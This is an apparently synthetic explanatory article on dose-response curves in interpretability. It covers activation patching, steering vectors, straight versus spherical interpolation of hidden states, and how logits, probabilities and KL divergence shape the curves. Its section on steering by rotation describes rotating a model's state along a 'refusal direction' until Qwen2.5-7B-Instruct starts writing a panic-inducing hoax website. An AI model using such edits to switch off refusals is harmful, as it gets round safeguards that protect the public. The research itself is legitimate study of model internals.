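# Dose-response curves in interpretability: varying the strength of an activation edit

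## Applying an activation edit by degrees

In interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, a dose-response curve shows how a network's output changes as a researcher edits one of its internal states with increasing strength. The name comes from pharmacology, where researchers measure the effects of increasing doses of a drug. Most of the work so far concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and the edit usually replaces or shifts a single vector of numbers partway through the computation. Researchers have often made such edits at only one strength, which can show whether the vector matters to the output, but they need to test intermediate strengths to learn how the output depends on it.

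### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first converts each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation. A ten-token prompt produces 320 activations in Gaperon, one per layer and position, and a researcher could edit any of them.

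Each layer adds to the vector that comes into it. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions, its feed-forward part processes each position separately, and both results go into a running total:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the state after any layer equals the initial vector plus every update so far, and that every later component takes that sum as its input. So a vector added at layer 10 stays in the sum to the end, although later layers may add something that cancels it.

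Before each attention or feed-forward layer, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a standard size. If an edit doubles every number in the state, the next layer receives almost the same input, because the state's direction has not changed. The effect of an added vector therefore depends on the hidden state's original length. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns the state by about 27 degrees, while the same addition to a state of length 100 turns it by about 3 degrees.

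After the last layer, the model normalises the activations again and multiplies them by a matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often track the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Many experimenters make their edit at the last position because the next-token prediction comes from there and it is the only position with access to the whole prompt.

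### One patch at full strength

Patching replaces a hidden state during a run with one from elsewhere. The usual method, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), uses two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the replaced state carried information about the landmark that the rest of the model used. Because both prompts are in English and state where something is, the patch preserves those features, whereas setting the state to zero would disrupt them along with the landmark information.

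The effect of a patch depends on which prompt supplies the activation and which receives it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that works only when A and B both work. Restoring A in a run where B is still corrupted changes nothing, while corrupting A in a clean run makes C fail. For the same reason, a series of partial patches from one prompt to the other may not mirror the series in the opposite direction.

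Suppose that a full patch moves the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" from 4 to −4. The patched state clearly matters, but this single result doesn't show how the difference changed as the edit got stronger. It may have fallen steadily, by two units for each quarter of the edit. It may have stayed near 4 until the edit was half complete and then dropped abruptly to −4. Or it may have reached −4 after a third of the edit and stayed there.

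Interactions with the rest of the network also affect the result most at a full patch. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that part of a patch's measured effect depends on the states of other components. This part grows with the distance between the original state and its replacement, and it becomes negligible where the model's response between the two is nearly linear. Smaller doses reduce the problem but don't remove it. According to Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, patching one site at a time, at any dose, reaches only a thin set of the model's possible states, where an interaction between two sites can be almost undetectable. They tested for such an interaction between two attention heads (separate units within the attention part) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Changing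 the first head altered the second head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so for that pair, the single-site measurement remained nearly accurate when the other head changed.

### Two ways to set the dose

The dose, written α, is the strength of the edit. The response is the output quantity the experimenter records at each dose, such as a logit difference, the distance between edited and unedited final states, or the share of generated texts that show some trait. Plotting response against dose gives the response curve.

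In the bounded design the dose runs along a path between two recorded hidden states, h_A and h_B:

h(α) = h_A + α(h_B − h_A)

At α = 0 the run is untouched, at α = 1 the patch is complete, and at α = 0.5 the hidden state is the average of the two. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used this design with pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Unedited, the small model Qwen2-0.5B continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". They took the hidden states after the first layer at the last position, tried 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final hidden state had moved from its unedited value. Dividing by the movement at α = 1 put every curve on a scale that ends at 1. (They were mapping what they call stable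 regions, areas within which the output hardly changes.)

In this version, the two sentences differ only in their last token, so after the first layer their hidden states differ only at the last position, and the full patch reproduces the run on the second sentence. Janiak and colleagues also used unrelated prompts. In that case, the earlier positions still come from the first prompt, so the full patch produces a mixture of the two runs. Some experimenters replace the straight line with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc, to control the vector's length along the path.

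Steering uses the open-ended design. Here the experimenter adds a multiple of a fixed vector v:

h(α) = h + αv

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, obtained v from a pair of contrasting prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through the model, recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted the second from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a number, the dose, and added the result to the hidden states of a third prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful". A dose of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative dose steers it in the opposite direction. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, also vary the strength of the edit, but they multiply the hidden state by a number instead of adding a separate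 vector. This is mathematically equivalent to adding a v that is a multiple of the hidden state itself.

The bounded and open-ended designs coincide when h is h_A and v is h_B − h_A, the difference between the two recorded states, because substituting these values into the second formula gives the first. For example, with two-number states h_A = (2, 1) and h_B = (5, 5), v is (3, 4). A dose of 0.5 then gives (3.5, 3), and a dose of 1 gives h_B. Doses above 1 continue along the same line past h_B, so a dose of 2 gives (8, 9). Kadu and colleagues allow such doses and call them extrapolation.

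The open-ended design usually has no h_B. When the "Love" minus "Hate" vector is added to a third prompt, every dose except zero produces a state that belongs to no recorded run. A dose of 1 only means adding v at the length it happened to have. If the experimenter shrinks v to a fifth of that length, a dose of 5 does what a dose of 1 did before. Published doses vary enormously as a result. Turner and colleagues typically stayed below 15. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends starting at about 0.005. The highest doses that Pinto (2026) tried in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* ranged from 13 in one model to 4,096 in another. These doses have no common unit, and comparing them across models means little without the lengths of the vectors and of the hidden states they are added to.

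The response also doesn't show where to stop increasing the dose. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that normalisation makes the logits approach a limit as the dose grows, without reaching it. The text has often become useless long before the logits get close to that limit, so experimenters have to choose a maximum dose and justify it.

### Threshold, midpoint, ceiling

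Most of the terms for describing these curves come from pharmacology. The numbers below are invented results for two steering vectors, P and Q, of equal length, added at the same layer of the same model. The response is the number of cheerful replies out of 100.

| Dose | Vector P | Vector Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 | 40 | 38 |
| 8 | 70 | 40 |
| 10 | 79 | 40 |
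| 12 | 80 | 40 |

The ceiling is the level at which the response stops rising, which is 80 for P and 40 for Q. The midpoint dose, or EC50, is the dose that produces half of the maximum effect. It is 6 for P and roughly 3.3 for Q, estimated by drawing a straight line between the readings at 2 and 4 (in practice, researchers fit a curve to all the points). Q is the more potent vector because it needs a smaller dose to reach half of its maximum effect, and P has the greater efficacy because its maximum effect is larger.

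A threshold is the lowest dose with a noticeable effect, and researchers have to choose what counts as noticeable. With a cut-off of 10 replies, P reaches its threshold at dose 4 and Q at dose 2. Published cut-offs are also conventions. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets the threshold at the strength where a judge's average score for the model's first attempt is 30 out of 100. Individual scores at that strength tend to be either good or terrible, so the average reflects a mixture of the two more than a typical reply.

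At dose 6 the two vectors look equal, with 40 replies against 38. At dose 2, Q has five times the effect of P, and at dose 12 it has half the effect. Pinto found the same problem in real measurements when comparing a steering vector's effect in ordinary chat with its effect in an agent, where the model works through a task with tools over several turns. A common summary divides the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so a measurement at a single dose could have made the agent look either more or less sensitive than chat. Pinto compares midpoint doses instead and calls a difference between them a potency shift. Pinto also measures "coherent efficacy", which concerns whether the output at a given dose still makes sense, not the height of the ceiling.

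The table above doesn't include that second measurement, but language models need it because a steered model can sound more and more cheerful until its sentences become incoherent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* therefore marks a flip point (where behaviour changes), a sweet spot, and a collapse point. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) instead reduces the curve to the slope of the best-fit straight line through the logit differences. For a curve like Q's, that slope averages the steep start and the flat end, so it describes neither part accurately.

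### From injection coefficients to whole curves

Researchers had already shifted the internal states of image generators along a "smile" direction before Turner and colleagues used an "injection coefficient" to set the strength of edits to language models in 2023. They chose its value largely by grid search, usually between 3 and 20, and noted that an addition can have any weight, whereas a token is either in the prompt or absent. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues then averaged the difference over many pairs of examples and used positive and negative coefficients to control how strongly a behaviour appeared. Interpolation between prompts followed in 2024, in studies of whether networks suppress small disturbances to their hidden states. In July, Heimersheim and Mendel reported in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*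 that they had moved hidden states in GPT-2 small by increasing amounts, both in straight lines and along a sphere, in random directions and towards the states of other texts. Janiak and colleagues extended the approach in September to models of up to seven billion parameters. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) again used pairs of sentences with different last words, along with the spherical path. In 2026, Taimeskhanov and colleagues published what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength, with tests on eleven language models.

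## Straight and spherical paths between two hidden states

An experimenter who wants hidden states between h_A and h_B can take them from the straight line that joins the two or from an arc. The straight line is the formula of the bounded design with its terms regrouped:

h(α) = (1 − α)h_A + αh_B

At α = 0.25 this gives three quarters of h_A plus one quarter of h_B. The arc needs the length and the direction of each state separately. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing h_A and h_B by their norms, r_A and r_B, leaves two vectors of length 1, u_A and u_B, which carry only direction. The cosine of the angle θ between them is their dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). Spherical interpolation, usually shortened to slerp, mixes the two directions:

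u(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ] u_A + [sin(αθ) / sin θ] u_B

Multiplying u(α) by a norm turns it back into a hidden state. For an angle of 90° and a dose of 0.5, both weights are 0.71, compared with 0.5 on the straight line, and the larger weights keep the vector at length 1. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that, unless the two directions are exactly opposite, u(α) has length 1 and is at an angle of αθ from u_A, so a dose of 0.25 covers a quarter of the angle.

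Slerp comes from computer animation. Shoemake (1985), in *Animating rotation with quaternion curves*, described the orientation of an object or camera with four numbers, treated them as a point on a sphere, and looked for smooth curves between these points. The formula works in any number of dimensions, and builders of generative models have adopted it. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) uses it in a model that generates text, and *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) applies it to the vector at each position of an image.

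### Running a sweep

1. Choose two prompts, a layer and a token position.
2. Run both prompts unedited. Save the hidden state at the chosen point from each run, along with the outputs.
3. Compute both norms and the angle between the states.
4. Build the grid of doses and calculate h(α) for each.
5. For each dose, run the first prompt again, overwrite the hidden state at the chosen point with h(α), and let the later layers run as usual. Record the response.
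6. Compare doses 0 and 1 with runs that don't use the interpolation formula.

The 50 evenly spaced doses used by Janiak and colleagues are a reasonable default grid. If they include both ends, the steps are 1/49 wide and no dose is exactly 0.5. Using 51 doses gives steps of 0.02 and includes the midpoint. It takes less compute to run 11 doses first and then add finer steps where the output changes fastest. The first pass alone can't distinguish a jump at 0.53 from a smooth rise between 0.5 and 0.6.

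Dose 0 puts h_A back where it came from, so the output should match the clean run up to rounding error. At dose 1, the output should match the result of patching in the saved h_B directly. If the prompts differ only in the edited last token, it should also match the unedited run on the second prompt. A mismatch at dose 0 often means that the code saves and overwrites the state at different points, such as saving it after the layer but overwriting it before. If only dose 1 is wrong, the slerp code may have produced a vector with h_B's direction but h_A's norm.

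These two checks can't detect errors between the endpoints. For example, code that follows the straight line and then rescales each point to the right norm, a common shortcut for slerp, passes at both ends. If the two norms are equal, it also gives the correct angle at a dose of 0.5. Measuring the angle from h_A at a dose of 0.25 reveals the error, because slerp should have turned by θ/4.

Doses above 1 are possible on both paths. *Local Consistency and Higher-Order Structure of Spherical Interpolation* (2026) notes that the slerp formula still works outside the range from 0 to 1, and that the path continues around the circle. If the states are 90° apart, a dose of 2 reaches the opposite of h_A and a dose of 4 returns to h_A. The straight path never returns to h_A, and as the dose grows, the direction of the edited state approaches that of h_B − h_A. On GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel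 scanned half a circle, from a recorded state to its opposite, and gave the dose in degrees from 0 to 180. The target state determined only the direction in which the path left the recorded state.

### How much the straight path shrinks

Suppose that both states have norm r. Multiplying out the square of the straight-line formula gives

|h(α)|² = r²[(1 − α)² + α² + 2α(1 − α) cos θ] = r²[1 − 2α(1 − α)(1 − cos θ)]

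The product α(1 − α) is largest at 0.5, so the vector is shortest at the midpoint. There the expression becomes r²(1 + cos θ)/2, which equals r² cos²(θ/2), and the norm is

|h(0.5)| = r cos(θ/2)

The straight line between two hidden states of norm r passes inside the sphere on which both lie, and it passes closer to the center as the angle between them widens. Its midpoint has norm 0.87r when the states are 60° apart, 0.71r at 90° and 0.5r at 120°.

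Janiak and colleagues expected most straight interpolations to stay close to a hypersphere (a sphere in many dimensions), because normalisation keeps hidden states close to it and the space has so many dimensions. High dimension alone would instead make most straight paths between random states cut well inside the sphere. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically around 1/√d in size, as *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* notes for its own vectors. The hidden states of Qwen2-0.5B, one of the models that Janiak and colleagues tested, have 896 entries, so the typical cosine would be about 0.03. Random states with that many entries would be within a few degrees of a right angle, and nearly every midpoint would have a norm close to 0.71r.

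The claim can still be true if real hidden states point in similar directions. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three models and compared the last-token states of different prompts. The average cosine was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, and it changed little from layer to layer. If the two states have equal norm r, the midpoint has a norm of about 0.77r at the lower cosine and 0.95r at the higher one. So the claim roughly holds for Pythia, but this is because all its states share a direction, not because of the number of dimensions.

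Whether 0.77r is still "close" depends on how much norms normally vary. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this variation on ten collections of text, three quarters of the way through each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of last-token norms was about 9% of the mean, so a midpoint 23% too short is roughly two and a half standard deviations below a typical state. In Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation was 53% of the mean, and the same shortfall would be unremarkable. Janiak and colleagues used none of these models, and unrelated Wikipedia prompts may be further apart than two sentences that differ in one word. The cosine from step 3 measures how far apart any particular pair is.

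### One arc at two speeds

The shrinkage is less harmful than one would expect from these numbers, because normalisation removes differences in length before the next layer uses the state. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its entries (the norm divided by √d) and then multiplies each entry by a learned number.

Every point on the straight line between h_A and h_B is a mixture of the two with positive weights, so its direction lies between theirs, in the plane that contains both. Slerp passes through the same directions, so after RMSNorm the two paths trace the same arc and differ only in how far along it they are at a given dose.

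To find the difference, place h_A at (r, 0) in that plane and h_B at (r cos θ, r sin θ). The point at dose α on the straight line is then (r(1 − α + α cos θ), rα sin θ). Dividing the second coordinate by the first gives the tangent of the angle φ through which the state has turned:

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

For two states at right angles, the paths compare as follows.

| Dose | Norm on the straight path | Angle turned, straight path | Angle turned, slerp |
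|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00r | 0° | 0° |
| 0.1 | 0.91r | 6.3° | 9° |
| 0.25 | 0.79r | 18.4° | 22.5° |
| 0.5 | 0.71r | 45° | 45° |
| 0.75 | 0.79r | 71.6° | 67.5° |
| 0.9 | 0.91r | 83.7° | 81° |
| 1 | 1.00r | 90° | 90° |

The straight path turns slowly at first, lags behind slerp until the midpoint, then moves ahead of it and slows down again. Its turning speed is inversely proportional to the squared norm, so it turns twice as fast in the middle as at the ends when the two states are 90° apart, and four times as fast when they are 120° apart. *SphereVAD* (2026), which describes a method for finding anomalies in video, gives this uneven speed as the reason for preferring slerp to a rescaled straight line.

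The uneven speed of the straight path bends the response curve. For two states 90° apart, a response that rises in proportion to the angle φ is a straight line with a slope of 1 on the slerp path. On the straight path, its slope is 0.64 at the ends and 1.27 in the middle, forming a mild S. An experimenter can remove this effect without new runs by plotting the response against φ instead of α. To measure the response at a chosen angle on the straight path, the experimenter sets α = sin φ / (sin φ + sin(θ − φ)). When θ = 90°, for example, reaching 22.5° requires a dose of 0.293.

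When the norms are unequal, the direction of the straight path lies closer to the longer state than it would with equal norms. The formula becomes tan φ = αr_B sin θ / ((1 − α)r_A + αr_B cos θ). If h_B is twice as long as h_A and at right angles to it, the straight path has turned 63° by the midpoint. LayerNorm, the older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the entries before it rescales. The two paths still follow the same arc, but θ must be the angle between the states after that subtraction, and slerp between the raw states no longer turns at an exactly constant speed.

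### Why the norm still matters

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that RMSNorm makes any earlier edit effectively norm-preserving. This is correct for the attention or feed-forward part that reads the normalised state. But the residual stream carries the unnormalised state forward, and if an edit shrinks that state, what a layer adds to it doesn't shrink in proportion.

Suppose attention adds a vector of length 0.3r at right angles to the state. At the midpoint between two perpendicular states of norm r, the spherical path's state still has norm r, and the addition turns it by 17°. The straight path's state has norm 0.71r and turns by 23°. A state of norm 0.5r would turn by 31°. Both paths give attention the same input at the midpoint, but the feed-forward part that follows receives two different directions.

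Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much a difference in norm can matter when the direction is the same. They tested seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with steering vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. In the first version of the edit, they added enough of the steering vector to each token's state to bring its cosine with that vector to a target of at most 0.7. In the second, they produced the same direction but restored the original norm. If a state starts at right angles to the steering vector, the first version increases its norm to 1.4 times the original at a cosine of 0.7.

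At high targets, restoring the norm made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text and lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Aparin and Gaintseva then varied only the norm. At a cosine of 0.7, raising it to 1.2 times the original cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a longer vector has room for both the added concept and the rest of the context.

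This is hard to reconcile with their finding that restoring the norms made almost no difference after they added the same fixed amount to every token, as ordinary steering does. They conclude that with a fixed amount, the spread of angles across tokens matters more than the norm, but they don't show why rescaling should be harmful in one case and harmless in the other. They also tested norms only between 0.9 and 1.2 times the original. The norm at the midpoint of a straight path between two states 90° apart is well below that range, so its effect on fluency is still unknown.

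### Norms, origin and subspace

Slerp supplies only a direction, and the experimenter has to choose the norm. Keeping r_A throughout isolates the effect of direction, but then dose 1 isn't the full patch unless the norms happen to match. A common solution is to interpolate the norm along a straight line and the direction along the arc:

h(α) = [(1 − α)r_A + αr_B] u(α)

If two hidden states are at right angles and have norms 80 and 120, a spherical path that interpolates the norm linearly has norm 100 at its midpoint, compared with 72 on the straight path. It also matches the original norms at both ends. In 2025, experiments on activation plateaus in GPT-2 Large used this method to keep the norms from becoming unusually small.

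An edit at several positions needs a separate norm for each position. Aparin and Gaintseva found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the norms was 7% of the mean across last tokens but 479% across all prompt tokens. The first token in Llama and Qwen models often has a very large norm, so using a single radius for the whole prompt would distort almost every state.

The slerp formula fails when the two states are almost parallel, because it divides one number close to zero by another. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found such states in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999, or an angle of about 0.8°. In 16-bit arithmetic, 0.9999 rounds to 1, so the calculated angle is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Computing the angle in 32-bit arithmetic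 solves this case. At even smaller angles, a straight line can safely replace the spherical path because the two are almost identical. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* switches to a rescaled straight line below 0.0001 radians.

States that point in opposite directions have no unique arc between them, just as every meridian is a shortest route from the North Pole to the South Pole. When the states are nearly opposite, a slight change in either can send the path a completely different way. The image generator's code picks an arbitrary arc once the states are within 0.1 radians (5.7°) of opposite, and ends it at the exact opposite of the starting state. This is harmless in training because such pairs hardly ever occur, but in a dose sweep the path would miss h_B by up to 5.7° and fail the check at dose 1. The straight path doesn't work for these pairs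 either, because its midpoint has almost no length, so it is better to choose another pair of prompts.

Slerp also depends on the choice of origin. Take the states (10, 1) and (10, −1). Seen from (0, 0), they are 11° apart, and the arc between them is nearly straight. If the experimenter first subtracts (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposite. The straight path is the same in both cases. The example is realistic because in many models the hidden states share a large component. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.75 between random text activations in the middle layers of one model, and 0.65 even between a text activation and an image activation. It therefore subtracts a shared centre before comparing text and image activations.

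For a sweep, it is usually better to center the arc on the zero vector, because RMSNorm computes the norm from there. An arc centered on the average hidden state keeps the distance from that average constant but lets the norm vary. Heimersheim and Mendel did not subtract their dataset's average.

Sometimes an experimenter wants to change only part of the state, such as the component in a plane that seems to carry one feature. Write P for the projection onto that subspace. The straight version is

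h(α) = h_A + αP(h_B − h_A)

At dose 1 the state matches h_B inside the subspace and h_A outside it, so the end check has to compare it with a patch of the subspace alone. For the spherical version, the experimenter applies slerp to Ph_A and Ph_B, then adds back the part of h_A outside the subspace. The angle of rotation within the subspace can be much larger than the angle by which the whole state rotates. For example, if the state's component in a plane has 20% of the state's norm, rotating that component by 180° rotates the full state by only 23°.

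### Steering by rotation

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 steer language models by rotating the hidden state instead of adding a vector to it. Vu and Nguyen rotate it within a fixed plane and leave everything outside that plane unchanged. One axis of the plane is a refusal direction, calculated as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The dose is the angle to which they rotate the component in the plane. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a hoax website meant to cause panic, it refused at 20°, offered only a description at 100°, began writing the site at 200°, and at 300° declined and suggested something harmless. Since 360° is the same state as 0°, the response must return to its starting point over a full circle.

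*Selective Steering* (2026) proves that earlier rotation methods of this kind do not keep the norm constant, and links this to incoherent output, especially in small models. Its replacement uses a rotation matrix that does preserve the norm, and edits only the layers that best separate the two kinds of prompt. A sweep over rotation angles therefore still needs a norm check at each dose.

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) uses slerp to rotate each token's state towards a truthful direction while keeping its norm. The direction is the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Unlike in a patch between two recorded states, dose 1 gives every edited token the same direction, so their states differ only in norm. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the correct answer 34% of the time without steering, 36%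 with a standard added vector and 50% with rotation. Its written answers also scored higher with rotation than with addition on a measure that combines truth and informativeness.

That comparison changes two things at once, because You and colleagues combine rotation with a gate. The gate rotates a token's state further the more it points away from the truthful direction, and leaves well-aligned tokens unchanged. The added vector had no gate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also compared gated rotation with addition, and warns that some of its results don't separate the effect of rotation from that of the gate, since it didn't run rotation without the gate.

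You et al. ran an ungated version in a separate sweep over ten strengths. They compared it with addition at strengths that reduced the effective rank of the token states (roughly, the number of directions over which the states spread) by the same amount. When effective rank fell by about 50, rotation was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions. This is better evidence for rotation itself, although it comes from one model and one test. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) also replaced its spherical update with a matched additive one and got weaker results on harmful prompts.

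Aparin and Gaintseva's results are less favourable. Rotation to a fixed cosine gave the best scores on the target behaviours, even at a moderate target of 0.5. At high targets, addition matched token by token produced the same directions with much less damage to fluency. They also tested whether the arc was a good path by moving the state sideways from a point on it, keeping its norm and its cosine with the steering vector fixed. Perplexity rose in almost every case, so the shortest turn towards the steering vector disturbed the models less than other turns that reached the same cosine.

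A fair comparison needs both methods on one dose scale. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses an angle from 0° to 180° for its rotation methods but leaves addition on a separate scale, with coefficients from −10 to 10. Aparin and Gaintseva give a formula that converts between them. For a state of norm r whose cosine with the steering direction is c, the amount of the unit vector that brings the cosine to γ is

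α = r[γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c]

A state at right angles to the steering direction, for example, needs 0.58r to reach a cosine of 0.5.

Rotation still requires choosing a maximum dose. You et al. varied the strength of their gated rotation in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the main multiple-choice measure rose from 32% at a strength of 0.4 to 46% at 1.0. Over the same range, the share of written answers that a judge model rated informative fell from 97% to 12%. The combined score for truth and informativeness was highest at 0.5.

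## Probabilities, log-odds and the sigmoid curve

The interpolation path determines which hidden states the later layers receive, but the shape of the response curve also depends on which output quantity the experimenter plots. If two people run the same sweep on the same model but plot different quantities, one may report a straight line and the other a sudden jump.

### One mechanism, five curves

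Suppose that a model chooses between two answers, A and B. An edit raises D, the logit of B minus the logit of A, in a straight line from −6 at dose 0 to 6 at dose 1. With only two possible answers, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function:

p(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

Solving for D gives D = log[p(B) / p(A)], so in this case the logit difference is also the log-odds of B. The table also lists the logarithm of p(B) and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the one at dose 0.

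| Dose | Logit difference D | p(B) | log p(B) | KL divergence from dose 0 | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −6.00 | 0 | A |
| 0.25 | −3 | 0.05 | −3.05 | 0.04 | A |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.68 | tie |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 3.02 | B |
| 1 | 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 | 5.97 | B |

The logits change by the same amount with each equal increase in dose, but the shape of the dose-response curve depends on the measure plotted. The logit difference follows a straight line, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, and the top answer changes in a single step. The log-probability rises and then levels off, which looks like saturation. The KL divergence barely moves over the first quarter of the range and later climbs almost in a straight line, which looks like a threshold.

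The steepness of the S depends on the slope of the line. The probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9 while D rises by 4.4, which takes 37% of the dose range in this example. If D ran from −20 to 20, the same rise would take 11% of the range, and a coarse sweep would show a jump. If D ran from −2 to 2, the probability would go from 0.12 to 0.88 along a nearly straight line. So a model that is very confident in both of its unedited answers will have a steep probability curve even if its logits change at a constant rate with dose. The dose at which the top answer flips also depends on the endpoints. If D runs from −9 to 3, the answer flips at a dose of 0.75, although nothing special happens to the hidden state at that dose.

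Heimersheim and Nanda show the same effect in a real model, with layers instead of doses on the horizontal axis. They patched GPT-2 medium on a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appeared as a jump in probability. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 but did not reflect any of the other changes.

Plotting the log-odds helps show which of two possible causes produced an S-shaped curve. If the log-odds form a straight line, the S comes from the conversion to probabilities. If they still bend or jump, the cause lies earlier, in the network or in the path (a straight path turns unevenly, which itself produces a mild S). Janiak and colleagues plotted a similar quantity, the logit difference between two prompts' top predictions, for three pairs of dissimilar prompts. It jumped in much the same way as the distance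 between final hidden states. The softmax can't have produced those jumps, because neither quantity passes through it.

### What each measure hides

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the other common measures. Apart from the final normalisation, the logit difference is a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds 2 to a logit has the same measured effect wherever the model started. The same addition can raise the probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting point. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the extreme example of an edit that raises a probability from 99% to 99.9999%. The token's logit has to rise by 9.22, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01.

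The main weakness of the logit difference is that it can't distinguish an undecided model from a broken one. An edit that damages the model indiscriminately pushes all the logits closer together, so D moves towards 0. In the example above, D = 0 at dose 0.5 could mean that the model gives each answer a probability of one half. In a real model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, it could also mean that every token is equally unlikely. This matters most at intermediate doses, where a broken model looks like one that has responded halfway.

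Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, plot a second curve instead. For each query they take one answer that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite, with probabilities P₊ and P₋, and compute:

preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

The second quantity falls if the model breaks, even while the first remains plausible. It is easy to interpret when the answers are single words. With longer answers, even a working model gives any particular pair of answers a tiny probability, so only the change from dose 0 is informative.

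When a probability is near 0 or 1, even a large change in the logits barely moves it. Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran into this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Two of the model's attention heads are known to make the correct name less likely. They altered a name in the prompt, restored one head at a time to its original output, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. In the altered run, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The cut-off was −0.027 and one of the two heads scored −0.022, so it went undetected when they measured probability, although both the logit difference and the KL divergence detected it.

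A dose-response curve plotted in probability also hides changes at its lower end. If D falls from −6 to −8 and then rises, the probability drops from 0.0025 to 0.0003 before rising again, and an ordinary plot doesn't show the reversal. Probability also exaggerates differences between sites. When Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

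The share of predictions that flip is an even coarser measure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this share interchange accuracy and prefers the fractional decrease in logit difference. On the same name-completion task, the average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. An edit that cut it to 0.5 on every prompt would remove 86% of the difference without flipping any prediction.

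The KL divergence compares the whole output distribution P₀ at dose 0 with the distribution P_α at dose α:

KL(P₀ || P_α) = Σ P₀(z) log[P₀(z) / P_α(z)]

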